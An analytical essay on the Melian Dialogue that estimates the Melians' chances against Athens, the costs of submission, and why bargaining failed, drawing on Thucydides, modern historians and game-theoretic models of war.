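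Even if the Melians believed the gods might intervene, they couldn't necessarily tell whose side the gods would take. The Athenian envoys claimed as good a right to divine favour as the Melians had, and recent events gave little sign that the gods protected people with a just cause. After surrendering in 427, the Plataeans failed to win mercy from their Spartan judges by appealing to the gods, to the oaths the Spartans' fathers had sworn, and to the Spartan dead buried in Plataean soil.

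The Spartans had also looked for a specific sign before they acted. In Thucydides' account, the Melians cite no sacrifice or oracle, only the justice of their cause and the fortune that had preserved their city for seven hundred years. By the standards of the time, they could reasonably hope for divine help, but they had too little evidence to count on it.

Divine help would have had to come through some event, such as a storm, an illness among the besiegers or the arrival of a Spartan fleet. A believer therefore had reason to rate the chances of such events somewhat higher than an unbeliever would, but not to count divine help as a separate chance of rescue.

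### What Sparta owed Melos

The Melians spoke most about help from Sparta, which they expected for the sake of honour and kinship. When the envoys scoffed at this, they argued that helping was also in Sparta's interest, because its other friends in Greece would stop trusting it if it betrayed its own colonists. They added that Melos was close to the Peloponnese, and that the sea towards Crete was wide enough for ships to slip past a patrol. If the ships could not get through, the Spartans could attack Athens' own territory or the allies Brasidas had not reached.

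The Athenian envoys replied that the Spartans, more than anyone else they knew, believed "that what they like doing is honorable and what suits their interests is just." The envoys argued that self-interest would make the Spartans cautious. They said the Spartans looked for superior strength before helping anyone, took many allies along even to attack a neighbour, and were unlikely to cross to an island while Athens controlled the sea.

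Sparta had no obligation to rescue Melos. Bosworth notes that Melos had no alliance or treaty to protect it, and Thucydides mentions no Spartan promise. The best evidence that Melos had earned some gratitude is the war fund inscription, found at Sparta, which lists gifts from cities and individuals. It records two from the Melians, one of 2,000 drachmas and one whose amount is lost.

Historians disagree about when the Melians gave this money. W. T. Loomis, who published a detailed study of the stone, dated it to 427, partly because he thought no Melians were left to make a gift between the massacre and 405. Bleckmann (1993), in *Sparta und seine Freunde im Dekeleischen Krieg*, answers that the Athenians killed only the men they caught, and that even fifty survivors could have formed a community in exile, called themselves "the Melians" and borrowed the money. He prefers a date around 409,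 though he admits he can't prove it. The list also includes a large gift from Ephesus, which didn't leave the Athenian alliance until 413 or 412, and he doubts the city would have openly paid Sparta while Athens still ruled the sea. CHANGE's *Contribution of Chian exiles to the Spartan war fund*, an entry in an Oxford database, gives a range of about 427 to 412.

Neither date helps the Melian case much. If the gifts came around 409, they are no evidence of what Sparta owed Melos in 416. If they came in 427, Sparta owed Melos a favour, but probably a small one. Bleckmann contrasts the 2,000 drachmas with the fifteen talents, or 90,000 drachmas, that Athens demanded from the island two years later, although he thinks Athens set this figure far too high. The Melians would also have seen how little help their gift brought, because Nicias ravaged their land in 426 and Thucydides mentions no Spartan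 response.

### Sparta's record

Mytilene was the closest precedent for help by sea. When it revolted in 428, it had much more to offer Sparta than Melos did, including a navy and the prospect of a wider revolt that would cut off Athens' revenue. Sparta made it an ally and summoned the other Peloponnesians to attack Athens by land and sea, but they were busy with the harvest and came slowly. Athens manned another hundred ships to show that it could fight Mytilene and the Peloponnesians at once, and the Spartans went home.

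Sparta then prepared a fleet of about forty ships under the admiral Alcidas, and sent an officer into the besieged city to announce that help was coming. The Mytilenians took heart and dropped the idea of coming to terms. But Alcidas wasted time on the voyage, and by Thucydides' account he reached the coast of Asia Minor about seven days after Mytilene had fallen. Two Athenian ships spotted him there, and he fled for home.

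A Melian could find some encouragement in this, since Sparta had sent a fleet across the Aegean and a faster admiral might have arrived in time. But Sparta had taken most of a year to send it, even for an ally far more valuable than Melos. Sparta had also tried the diversion the Melians were suggesting. While Alcidas was at sea, a Peloponnesian army invaded Athenian territory and did more damage than in any earlier invasion but one, yet the Athenians kept up the siege.

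Brasidas had been much more successful. Starting in 424, he took the city of Amphipolis and drew several of Athens' northern allies into revolt. But he had marched there overland, while Melos could be reached only by sea, and he had died in 422.

The example of Scione should have worried anyone counting on another commander like Brasidas. Bosworth describes how Brasidas praised its people for revolting although their position on a peninsula made them almost islanders, and told them that Sparta would regard them as its truest friends. He then took most of his troops inland to help the king of Macedon in a private war, leaving eight hundred hoplites to defend Scione and Mende. Athens sent about three thousand men against them. Thucydides records no Spartan attempt to relieve Scione during the siege, and in the Peace of Nicias Sparta abandoned everyone in the town except Brasidas' own soldiers.

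The Melians' best evidence for a rescue was more recent. In the winter of 419–418, while the peace was in force, Sparta got three hundred men past the Athenians by sea to Epidaurus, a Peloponnesian city at war with Argos. Athens recorded on the treaty stone that Sparta had broken its oaths and sent raiders back to Pylos, but did nothing more. Thucydides adds that the Argives tried to storm Epidaurus a few months later and failed. So Sparta would sometimes take a small risk at sea, and the treaty could survive it.

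But Melos would have been harder to help, because Epidaurus was on Sparta's own peninsula and had no Athenian fleet blockading it. Three hundred extra soldiers would also have made the food on Melos run out sooner, unless they brought plenty of grain. And even Epidaurus had found its allies unreliable. When it called on them in the summer of 419, some excused themselves because it was a holy month, and others came as far as the frontier and stopped.

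By 416 Sparta seemed even less inclined to take risks for its friends. Earlier that summer the Athenian general Alcibiades had sailed to Argos and seized three hundred citizens he suspected of favouring Sparta, and Thucydides mentions no Spartan reaction. During the siege of Melos, the Athenians at Pylos took a great deal of plunder from Spartan land. Sparta still did not renounce the treaty, and only gave its people permission to raid the Athenians if they wished. That winter it planned to invade neighbouring Argos, but Thucydides reports that unfavourable sacrifices stopped that invasion too. The Melians couldn't have known what would happen during the siege when they refused, but they could have known about Scione and the three hundred Argives.

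### The return of 405 BC

Sparta did eventually act for Melos. In 405 its admiral Lysander destroyed the Athenian fleet. Xenophon writes in *Hellenica* that the Athenians lay awake the night the news arrived, afraid that they would suffer what they had done to the Melians. On his way to blockade Athens, Lysander gathered as many surviving Melians as he could and gave them back their city. Plutarch's *Life of Lysander* includes this among the measures that pleased all the Greeks. Bleckmann thinks that righting such wrongs had been a theme of Spartan propaganda, and identifies one of Lysander's captains as a Melian.

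Lysander's restoration of the surviving Melians makes it harder to dismiss the Melians' argument that Sparta had a reputation to protect, but it is much weaker evidence about the odds of a rescue in 416. He came eleven years later, when Athens had no fleet left to stop him, which fits the Athenian envoys' claim that Sparta would help only from a position of strength. Kinship was not the deciding factor, since he also restored the people of Aegina and Scione, who were not Spartan colonists.

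If anything, the events of 405 favour submission. Xenophon writes that every Greek city except Samos deserted Athens immediately after the battle of Aegospotami. If Melos had become a subject ally in 416, it would probably have left the empire then too, with its men still alive. No one could have predicted this in 416. Leaving the empire also did not always mean freedom, because Lysander replaced the governments of many cities with boards of ten men. Still, the desertions are evidence that Melos might have regained its independence by submitting and waiting, rather than that it could have kept it by fighting.

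### A range for the odds

The evidence can't give an exact figure for *p*, the Melians' chance of staying independent after refusing, but it rules out high ones. The table gives a sceptical and a hopeful estimate for each way Melos might have kept its independence. Each estimate assumes that the ways listed above it have failed.

| How Melos stays independent | Sceptical | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|
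| Athens leaves by choice | 3% | 10% |
| Melos outlasts the siege without help | 2% | 10% |
| Spartan help saves the city | 1% | 10% |
| Any of these | 6% | 27% |

The hopeful figure for Sparta is based on a 30% chance that it would send a force and a one in three chance that the force would arrive in time and succeed. This is generous, because Sparta was at peace with Athens and had promised Melos nothing. The sceptical figure is based on a 5% chance that Sparta would send help and a one in five chance that the help would succeed. A one in ten chance of outlasting the siege is also generous, because Potidaea, Mytilene and Scione had all tried and failed.

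A defensible estimate of the chance of rescue is therefore about 5% to 25%, though a devout Melian might have put it slightly higher. Even 27% is below the 33% needed to justify refusal for someone who valued submission at 0.2 and expected defeat to be fairly mild.

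## What would submission have cost, and whom?

The Melians' odds were poor even on a hopeful estimate, so the case for refusing depends on how bad life under Athens would have been. The Melian leaders called it slavery. De Ste. Croix (1954) points out in *The Character of the Athenian Empire* that Greeks used that word for any loss of a city's freedom, however slight. Bosworth objects that submission was slavery "only in the most metaphorical sense," while resistance could lead to actual enslavement.

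### Life as a subject ally

In Thucydides' *The Peloponnesian War*, the envoys call their terms moderate but don't say how much tribute Athens would want. The best guide is the fifteen talents that Athens had demanded in 425 and Melos had never paid. Attic Inscriptions Online's translation, *Decrees about reassessment of tribute of the Delian League, 425/4 BC*, lists the same figure for Naxos and Andros, both much larger islands.

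A drachma was about a day's wage for a skilled labourer (Lambert 2017, *Two Inscribed Documents of the Athenian Empire*). If Melos had three thousand inhabitants, the 90,000 drachmas a year that Athens demanded would have come to thirty days' skilled wages for every man, woman and child. That is so much that either the island had more people or Athens asked for too much. De Ste. Croix takes the figure as a sign that Melos was prosperous, and notes that it seems to have issued many new coins shortly before the siege. A study quoted in the encyclopedia article *Siege of Melos* puts the demand at about twice the amount expected for an island of its size.

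Athens probably collected less than it asked for. Before the war Andros had paid only six talents, which would have cost Melos twelve days' wages a head. But if the Athenian politician Andocides remembered correctly, Athens was still taking in more than 1,200 talents a year after the peace of 421, so the Melians could not count on pre-war rates.

Athens also enforced payment. Under a decree from the 420s, translated in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decrees about the tribute of the Delian League ("Kleonymos' Decree")*, Athens named the cities that had not paid in full and sent five men to collect what they owed. Cities could contest their assessments, but only in Athenian courts. In a surviving fragment of a speech for Samothrace, the speaker pleads that the island is high and rugged and that little of it can be farmed. Every city on the list of 425 also had to bring a cow and a suit of armour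 to Athens for its great festival, held every four years.

Submission would also have required Melos to fight for Athens. About fifteen hundred of the hoplites who landed on the island in 416 came from the allies and the islands, and the Melians might soon have had to besiege someone else. Many of Athens' allies went to Sicily in 415. De Ste. Croix recounts that when part of the army there was about to surrender, the Syracusans offered freedom to any islanders who changed sides. Few accepted, and the rest could expect death or slavery.

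The fullest surviving record of how Athens controlled a subject city concerns Chalkis, on the island of Euboea. Chalkis revolted and came to terms, probably in 446. Every adult man there had to swear to obey the Athenian people, pay the tribute and report anyone who planned a revolt. Athens held hostages and declined to return them for the time being. Chalkis kept its own council and could call its own officials to account, but anyone facing death, exile or loss of citizenship in such a case could appeal to a court in Athens. The Melians had not rebelled, so they might have hoped for looser terms.

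Submission would probably have changed the city's foreign policy more than most Melians' daily lives. They would have kept their farms, families and local cults while paying more and sometimes serving abroad. For a Melian who didn't find subjection disgraceful, 0.6 seems a reasonable value for it on the scale where independence is 1 and destruction is −1.

### Would Athens have kept its word?

Had the Melians submitted, they would have depended on Athens to honour its promise that they could keep their land. Athens sometimes swore to such promises. In the settlement with Chalkis, its councillors and jurors swore not to expel the inhabitants, destroy the city or punish anyone without trial. But Lambert points out that the Athenian assembly could still authorise punishments without trial, and that the whole oath held only while Chalkis obeyed.

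Tribute was the term most likely to change. In 425 Athens raised Chalkis's tribute from three talents to ten and Eretria's from three to fifteen, and ruled that no city should pay less than before unless its land could not support more. Athens did not raise every city's tribute (Carystus stayed at five talents), but a Melian had good reason to expect that it would later raise whatever amount it first set.

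The record on survival was better. Naxos, the first ally to revolt, was still paying tribute half a century later. Thasos revolted in about 465, held out for more than two years and received harsh terms, but its people kept their city. Thera is the closest comparison to Melos, since it also traced its origins to Sparta and was outside the Athenian alliance in 431. By 425 Athens had assessed its tribute at five talents, and no ancient writer mentions a massacre or expulsion there.

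Aegina is the most worrying case. It had paid thirty talents a year before the war and had not revolted, yet in 431 Athens expelled its people and settled Athenians on their land. Athens blamed the Aeginetans for helping to bring on the war and thought the island too close to the Peloponnese to leave in their hands. The Melians, who boasted of how near they were to the Peloponnese, might have wondered whether Athens would someday decide that Melos was too close as well.

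Athens did have a reason to be fairly lenient with a city that submitted. If it seized the land of people who had just submitted, the next island would have less to gain by submitting. This incentive would have protected Melos more from an early and flagrant betrayal than from a slow rise in tribute, which other cities would have noticed less and were already suffering.

Hervey considers whether the Melians feared that giving in would invite further demands, a fear that political scientists have also studied in modern weak states. He compares it with the Athenian statesman Pericles' case in 431 against lifting a trade embargo on neighbouring Megara. Pericles argued that if Athens yielded to Sparta on a small matter, Sparta would soon ask for something larger. Hervey thinks the Melians had reason to expect more demands, but he denies that this justified refusing, because even if Athens had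 broken its terms, the Melians would have been better off than dead or enslaved.

Aegina's history largely supports him. Its people lost their homes, and in 424 Athens attacked the place where Sparta had resettled many of them and executed those it captured. But others survived, and Lysander brought some of them back in 405.

Still, Hervey's reply compares broken terms with certain destruction, and the Melians were comparing them with a gamble. Suppose a Melian values submission at 0.2 if Athens keeps its terms and −0.4 if it doesn't, and thinks there is a one in three chance that it won't. Submission is then worth

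2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × (−0.4) = 0.

If he expects defeat to be fairly mild, worth −0.2, his break-even probability falls from 33% to 17%. A hopeful estimate of 27% would then justify refusing.

But someone who expects Athens to cheat a city that yields has little reason to expect it to spare a city that resists. The value of −0.2 for defeat was based on a one in five chance of a massacre. If distrust leads them to raise that chance to one in two, defeat is worth −0.5 and they again need a 33% chance of success. Fear of broken promises therefore strengthens the case for refusal mainly for people who doubt Athens' word but still expect it to show restraint after a siege.

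The Melians had a better argument for resisting at once. If they submitted and later rejected a new demand, Athens would treat them as rebels, whom it had punished most harshly. But waiting might bring a better opportunity to resist. Boeotia, on the mainland north of Athens, had broken free in 447 or 446 after about ten years of Athenian control. Islands had done worse because Athens could reach them by sea, and the revolts of Naxos, Thasos, Samos and Euboea had all failed. If the Melians had submitted, they would probably have had to wait until Athens lost its fleet before they could break free.

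### The few and the many

These calculations treat the Melians as one person, but only some of them made the decision. Thucydides writes that the Melians had the Athenian envoys speak to "the magistrates and the few" rather than to the people. Bosworth thinks this meant dozens of men rather than hundreds. The envoys remarked that the arrangement was meant to stop the people from hearing a persuasive speech with no chance for rebuttal.

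These men had more to lose by submitting than most Melians did. Athens often favoured democracies, and in the 450s it set up a democratic council at Erythrai, on the coast of Asia Minor. At Samos in 440, local opponents of the government persuaded Athens to install a democracy. Even if Athens left the Melian government alone at first, the rulers' opponents could have called on it for help later. Such help could lead to bloodshed, as it did in 425, when an Athenian force helped the democrats of Corcyra, an island off western Greece, wipe out their rivals. The envoys promised that the Melians would keep their land but said nothing about who would govern.

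Suppose a member of the ruling group expected submission to end in his exile or worse, and valued it at −0.5. If defeat meant destruction, he would need a 25% chance of success to justify refusing, and a hopeful estimate of 27% would be just enough. The farmer who valued submission at 0.6 would still need 80%. The two could agree about the siege, the Spartans and Athenian cruelty, and still have reason to disagree about whether the city should submit. Women could not vote under either kind of government and had even less to gain from preserving this one, but they and their children faced slavery if the city fell.

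Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party, the agent, decides on behalf of another, the principal, but has interests of its own. Hervey traces the idea to the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who observed that rulers receive most of the benefits of war while their people bear most of the burdens. In Hervey's model of Melos, the oligarchs would probably lose a war with Athens if they refused to submit, and would probably be overthrown by their own subjects if they submitted. Refusal could then be instrumentally rational for the oligarchs and still be a terrible choice for the population.

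De Ste. Croix gives the model wider historical support. He argues that ordinary people in the subject cities generally preferred Athenian rule, and that small wealthy groups led most of the revolts. At Mytilene, a Spartan commander gave the common people heavy weapons for a final attack on the besiegers, but the people promptly turned on their own rulers. At Chios in 412, the conspirators didn't dare tell the people of their plan to revolt until a Spartan force had arrived.

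Thucydides' own generalisations contradict this, since he says that Athens' subjects were eager to escape its rule. De Ste. Croix replies that Thucydides' detailed reports of individual cities are better evidence than his summaries. This is a fair point, but even those reports include exceptions such as Scione, which seems to have revolted with broad support. The people of Melos had also never lived under Athenian rule or, as far as anyone knows, had a democracy that Athens protected, so they may have had less reason than people elsewhere to welcome Athenian control.

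### Did the rulers act for themselves?

Hervey eventually rejects his own model. He points out that Athens did not overthrow every oligarchy in its alliance, and had left the one at Mytilene in place until it revolted. Chios, which sent six ships against Melos, may also have been a moderate oligarchy. The Melian rulers could have taken only limited comfort from these examples, because Mytilene and Chios were privileged allies that supplied ships instead of tribute. Mende is more reassuring because it kept its constitution even after a revolt, though its common people had turned against the rebels.

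Hervey also notes that oligarchy and democracy do not come up again after the dialogue's opening lines, which would be odd if the rulers mainly feared losing power. But men who wanted to keep their positions would hardly have told the Athenians so, and an appeal to seven hundred years of freedom sounded better to everyone, perhaps even to the rulers themselves.

His strongest objection is that war was also dangerous for the rulers. A siege would make the people hungry, and defending the city might mean arming them, as it had at Mytilene. If the city fell, Athens was likely to execute the leaders who had persuaded it to fight, even if it spared everyone else. If a ruler put the chance of success at 15%, refusal would make sense only if he valued submission below −0.7. Self-interest can therefore explain the refusal only if the rulers were hopeful about the war or very frightened of what would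 follow submission.

The Melian leaders may have kept the talks closed because they feared a split, or because they wanted to keep a dangerous negotiation under control, so the closed talks also don't show that the people disagreed with them. Bosworth mentions that the government of Mantinea later refused to let a Spartan king address its assembly, at a time when the public was enthusiastic about the policy he opposed. In 425 Spartan envoys asked Athens for private talks because they thought they could bargain better that way.

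The best evidence of divided interests inside Melos is Thucydides' mention of "some treachery taking place inside" at the end of the siege. De Ste. Croix infers that the common people probably did not fully share their rulers' passion for independence. Bosworth says more cautiously that the betrayal supports this view but does not confirm it.

The betrayal of Melos is weak evidence that most Melians wanted to surrender. Thucydides doesn't say who the traitors were, how many there were or what they wanted. They could have been democrats or members of the ruling group trying to save themselves, and in several northern cities a small faction had let the Spartans in. The Melians had also held out for months and broken through the Athenian lines twice, which would have been difficult if most of the men wanted to surrender. De Ste. Croix answers that Mytilene also resisted stubbornly before its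 people turned against their rulers.

The timing makes the betrayal even harder to interpret. By the winter the city was starving, and hunger had earlier led the people of Mytilene to threaten surrender unless their rulers shared out the food. A Melian who helped the besiegers that winter because his family was hungry may have supported the refusal the previous summer.

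## Why did the two sides not reach a deal?

Athens paid for months of siege to take a city that it then had to repopulate, and the Melians lost their lives or their freedom. Both would have done better with a settlement that gave Athens the same control of the island without a fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) treats the failure to reach such settlements as the central puzzle about war. Fighting destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so an explanation of a war has to show both why each side expected to gain from fighting and what kept them from a bargain that would have left both better off.

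### The bargaining range

Fearon imagines two people dividing $100. If they can't agree, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. These splits make up the bargaining range, which exists because a fight would cost them $40 in total.

The same reasoning applies to control of Melos. Let 0 stand for an island as independent as before and 1 for the full submission that Athens demanded. Athens wins a war with probability *p* and then takes everything. The fighting does harm *a* to Athens and *m* to Melos, each measured against what that side has at stake. Athens can expect *p* − *a* from fighting, so it will accept no less than that in a settlement. Melos can expect to keep 1 − *p* − *m*, so it will concede at most *p* + *m*. Both sides prefer any settlement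 between *p* − *a* and *p* + *m* to war, and such settlements exist as long as war does them some harm.

Suppose Athens expects a 95% chance of winning and losses from fighting worth 0.05 of what is in dispute. It will accept no less than 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the Melians agree about the odds and expect losses of 0.30, fighting is worse for them than conceding everything, because 0.95 + 0.30 = 1.25 is more than the whole. But if they think Athens has only a 40% chance, they will concede at most 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, which is less than Athens will accept, so no deal is possible.

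| Athens' chance of winning, as the Melians see it | Most the Melians would concede | Settlements both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Everything | 0.90 to 1 |
| 73% | Everything | 0.90 to 1 |
| 65% | 0.95 | 0.90 to 0.95 |
| 40% | 0.70 | None |

The bargaining range closes only if the Melians put their own chances of winning above 40%. Even at the hopeful estimate of 27%, full submission would have been better for them than war. Their expected losses from war should also rise with their chance of defeat, since much of the loss comes from what a victorious Athens might do to them. With this taken into account, their estimate would have to be even higher than 40% to close the range.

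Dal Borgo, who applies Fearon's model to the dialogue, thinks both sides were too optimistic, because Athens had more trouble taking the city than its envoys had predicted. But more realism in Athens alone would not have produced a deal. If Athens had put its chances at 85%, it would still have wanted at least 0.80, and the confident Melians in the bottom row would have conceded only 0.70.

The cost of 0.05 would be too low if Athens had wanted only the island's tribute. At the rate Athens paid its hoplites at Potidaea, keeping a thousand men at Melos for six months would have cost about sixty talents. If Athens had valued the tribute at twenty years of six talents, the siege would have cost half of that. Athens would then have settled for 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, and even very confident Melians would have agreed. But sixty talents was only a twentieth of the 1,200 or so that Athens was reportedly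 collecting from its empire each year. If Athens thought that a year of that revenue depended on its reputation, the cost comes to 0.05. So Athens' concern for its other subjects may have ruled out a deal that both sides would have accepted if only Melos had been at stake.

### What neutrality was worth to Athens

The Melians offered to stay neutral and friendly. On the scale used here, that offer was worth close to 0 to Athens, which would have received no tribute, troops or harbour. Even if a promise not to help Sparta was worth 0.1, Athens would have accepted it only if it expected its losses from fighting to be at least 0.85.

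The Melians tried to raise that cost with much of what they said, including their warnings about the other neutrals and about Athens' own possible fall. *After Melos* (2015), a Crooked Timber blog post, calls their resistance a bad bet but their arguments sound enough to have convinced a rational great power. In 405 the Athenians did expect to suffer what they had done to Melos, which gives this view some support. But in 416 such a defeat was a distant possibility, and it would have had to seem much closer to raise the cost of a siege from 0.05 to 0.85.

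The Athenian envoys also thought that neutrality would harm Athens, because its subjects would see it as weakness. If they were right, a treaty of neutrality would have left Athens worse off than before the fleet sailed, when Melos was free but Athens had not publicly accepted its freedom. The Melians needed to offer something that other cities would recognise as a concession, so warmer promises of friendship would not have helped.

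### Why talking did not close the gap

Fearon argues that disagreement about the odds does not fully explain a war between rational opponents. He cites the economist John Harsanyi, who held that two rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. If their estimates differ, at least one of them must know something the other doesn't, and they could avoid a harmful mistake by sharing it. Fearon argues that they don't because each can gain by lying.

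Both sides at Melos had private information. The Melians knew how much grain they had stored and how loyal their people were, while the envoys had a better idea of how long Athens would pay for a siege. The Melians would have wanted to claim they had two years of grain even if they had only enough for two months, so the envoys had little reason to believe them. Athens had backed its threat by landing an expensive army. The Melians could prove their strength only by holding out, and by then the war would have begun.

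Private information can also make an ultimatum a reasonable gamble for the side that issues it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes the trade-off between making a generous offer, which is more likely to succeed, and keeping more for oneself. Suppose Athens doesn't know whether the Melians would concede everything, worth 1, or only 0.95. If it asks for 0.95, it gets 0.95 either way. If it asks for everything, it gets 1 if the Melians give in and a war worth 0.90 if they don't. Demanding everything is the better choice as long as Athens thinks the Melians are more likely than not to give in. The envoys seem to have thought their case persuasive, since they accused the Melian leaders of keeping it from the people. Athens may therefore have missed a possible deal by taking a calculated risk. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of formal models, also finds that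 an ultimatum can be the best strategy for the side making it and still lead to war.

Hidden facts explain the disagreement about Sparta less well. A secret Spartan promise would have been the Melians' strongest argument, but they never claimed to have one. They and the envoys disagreed about how to interpret Sparta's past behaviour, which both sides knew. Fearon attributes this kind of disagreement to bounded rationality, people's limited ability to work through complicated problems, and does not count it as a disagreement between fully rational opponents.

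The argument about the gods was even harder to settle, because neither side was holding back evidence that could have changed the other's mind. Harsanyi's principle assumes that people start from the same general beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned. But people who start with different beliefs about the gods can share everything they know and still disagree about the odds. Serafim points out that contemporaries did not regard such beliefs as irrational. An oracle might have served as common evidence, but the Athenian envoys had already listed oracles among the false hopes that ruin people.

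Powell notes that private information explains long conflicts poorly, because fighting teaches each side how strong and determined the other is. By the winter of 416, the besieged Melians knew that no Spartan fleet had come and that Athens was sending reinforcements. If different estimates had been the only obstacle in the summer, the two sides should have been able to reach a deal by then. Thucydides reports no new talks, so they may have faced another obstacle as well.

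### Promises that neither side could guarantee

The obstacle may have been a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it. The Melians had some reason to doubt that Athens would keep its terms if they submitted early, and the problem grew worse during the siege. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem. Opening the gates is such a shift, because a besieged city can then no longer wear down the besiegers by holding out and depends on their goodwill. A promise of mercy from the generals might not have bound Athens either, since the assembly might have objected to it. The assembly had censured the generals at Potidaea for settling without its approval.

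Athens had similar doubts about Melian neutrality. Melos lay close to the Peloponnese, had turned openly hostile after the raid of 426 and expected help from Sparta. Melos could have promised to stay out of the war, but if Athens had later suffered a serious defeat, little would have stopped it from joining Sparta. Hostages might have made the promise more reliable, but the Melians offered none, and handing any over would itself have looked like submission.

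Baliga and Sjöström discuss another kind of commitment problem, which they name after Ethelred, the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave. If payments make the recipient stronger, they may only lead to larger demands. This was a minor danger for Melos, because Athens could already overpower the island and a few more talents would have made little difference. Athens had more reason to worry about its own concessions. If a free Melos encouraged other cities to revolt, a compromise would have strengthened those cities against Athens, and no agreement with the Melians could have prevented that.

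### Could the two sides have divided Melian freedom?

Fearon's remaining explanation is that some stakes do not allow compromise. Baliga and Sjöström mention research on disputes over sacred places, where each side may accept only complete victory, and on pride and ideology, which can have the same effect. The Melians often spoke of freedom in this way, describing war and slavery as their only choices.

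Fearon doubts that many disputes are over something indivisible, because most involve several issues and one side can usually pay the other. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Carthage, which avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents. Athens also wanted several separate things from Melos, including tribute, troops and control of foreign policy. The treaty of 421 had already separated tribute from alliance for six northern cities, so Greeks could at least imagine a city that paid Athens and stayed out of its wars.

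Powell adds that war is avoidable even when the prize can't be divided, because the two sides could draw lots for it. If Athens and Melos agreed that Athens had a 95% chance of winning, they could have held a draw with the same odds. Athens would have avoided the siege, and the Melians would have had the same 5% chance of freedom without the hunger or the risk of massacre. But if Athens had lost the draw, it would still have had an army on the island. Powell concludes that an indivisible stake is really a commitment problem, since a bargain exists but nobody can enforce it.

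The Melians might have thought it shameful to draw lots for their city, even though they were willing to gamble its freedom on a siege. They may have felt that losing a war was honourable in a way that losing a lottery was not. If so, they also cared about how they lost their freedom, and a model that only considers who controls the island leaves that out.

### The moves that Waelchli and Shah think were missed

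Waelchli and Shah (1994), in *Crisis Negotiations Between Unequals*, analyse the talks with modern negotiation theory. They trace the imbalance partly to each side's best alternative to an agreement, meaning what it could do if the talks failed. Athens could use the army it had already landed, while the Melians could hope for Spartan help. Waelchli and Shah conclude that the Melians overrated their alternative, and they cite experimental evidence that negotiators tend to do so.

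Waelchli and Shah are just as critical of Athens. By landing an army before talking, Athens created a crisis that left the Melians frightened, hostile and without time to prepare proposals. It also made what Waelchli and Shah call an irrevocable commitment to taking Melos, because a great power that had gone so far could not leave with nothing. They think this gave the Melians considerable bargaining power, because the outcome now depended on the Melians' answer, but the Melians failed to use it.

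The economist Thomas Schelling's account of haggling, which Baliga and Sjöström quote, suggests instead that the landing strengthened Athens. When each side knows the other's limit, the first to make a firm offer wins, because only the other side can then prevent a breakdown. Which reading is right depends on what Athens had committed itself to. If it needed full submission, the Melians could choose only between the two outcomes it had set. If it needed only some concession, they might have offered a modest tribute and a public alliance in return for keeping their own government and staying out of Athenian campaigns. They never tried this, although a refusal would have left them no worse off.

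Waelchli and Shah suggest a similar exchange. They think Athens wanted to appear strong, collect tribute and gain a base near the Peloponnese, while the Melians wanted to rule themselves. The Melians might have given up their loose loyalty to Sparta, and the two sides might have negotiated the amount of tribute. Waelchli and Shah admit that this proposal is somewhat idealistic and would have required Athens to discuss its interests before committing itself. In the summer of 416, with the army ashore, such a deal was possible only if the generals had some freedom to change the terms.

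They also propose a mediator, perhaps a close ally of Athens. Chios would have been an obvious candidate, since it had ships at Melos and kept its own fleet and government. Baliga and Sjöström's survey suggests that mediation can work if the two sides agree about the military odds and are unsure only of how much the other wants to avoid fighting. The mediator can then propose a division that matches their strength, and both will accept it. If one side has private information about the odds, no procedure can guarantee peace. A Chian mediator might have helped to set the tribute, but he could not have told the Melians whether the gods or Sparta would save them.

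The last opportunity Waelchli and Shah describe is a coalition with either Sparta or the cities that paid tribute to Athens. A formal alliance with Sparta before 421 might have given Melos a stronger claim to help, though Sparta abandoned Scione, which had such a claim. Organising Athens' subjects would have been much more dangerous, because it would have confirmed the envoys' fear that free islands encouraged revolt and might have brought the fleet sooner.

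Athens missed an opportunity to reassure the men making the decision. It could have sworn to let the existing government stay, which would have meant giving up little. A ruler who expected submission to end in his exile might have valued that guarantee more than a lower tribute, provided he believed it.

We can say the two sides missed all these moves only if Thucydides recorded every serious proposal. Waelchli and Shah assume that his account is accurate, but he composed the speeches himself. Antonazzi (2025), in *Thucydides and the Negotiation Tool*, reads the dialogue as one of the earliest analyses of negotiating technique. If that was Thucydides' purpose, he might have left out haggling over talents and hostages to keep the argument about power and justice clear.

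### Why the weaker side appealed to justice

The Melians spent much of their time arguing about fairness, although this changed neither the odds of winning nor what Athens would lose by fighting. The economist Yanis Varoufakis designed an experiment to find out why people in a weak position argue like this. His 1994 paper *Moral rhetoric in the face of strategic weakness*, an early version of an article he published in 1997, takes the Melians as its starting point. The historian Neville Morley describes the experiment in Good Authority.

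Varoufakis gave one player in each pair a strategic advantage. Both players gained if both co-operated, and at least one lost in every other outcome. But each was tempted to cheat a co-operative partner and had reason to fear being cheated, so a player who cared only about winnings had no reason to co-operate. Players met a different opponent each round, which kept them from building trust, and they took turns in the stronger and weaker roles.

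Some players co-operated anyway, and the same people did so more when they played the weaker role. Since the players switched roles, differences in character can't explain the pattern. Varoufakis then ran several variations of the game. Stronger players tended to choose the aggressive move even when they expected co-operation. Over time, weaker players became more co-operative even as stronger ones became less so. Some weaker players co-operated with opponents they expected to cheat them. Varoufakis describes a "quasi-moral urge to cooperate" that comes with being weak. He also thinks the results support the Athenian envoys' claim that anyone with their power would act as they did.

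A later experiment gives figures for a related game. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, recruited 640 people, mostly students in Sydney. In most sessions each player drew a red or blue card at random and kept that colour throughout, so roles did not rotate. Players first chose between an aggressive move ("hawk") and a yielding one ("dove") for 32 rounds:

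- Two hawks lost 2 Australian dollars each.
- Two doves won 1 each.
- A hawk that met a dove won 2, and the dove got nothing.

The colours gave nobody any real advantage. Yet in 15 of the 16 sessions that began with this game, players of one colour came to play hawk against players of the other, who gave way.

The researchers then added a co-operative move for another 32 rounds. Two co-operators won 3 each, but when a hawk met a co-operator, the hawk won 4 and the co-operator lost 1. Co-operating was therefore never the most profitable reply, whatever the other player did. The table shows the results of the last 11 rounds in the sessions where one colour had gained the upper hand.

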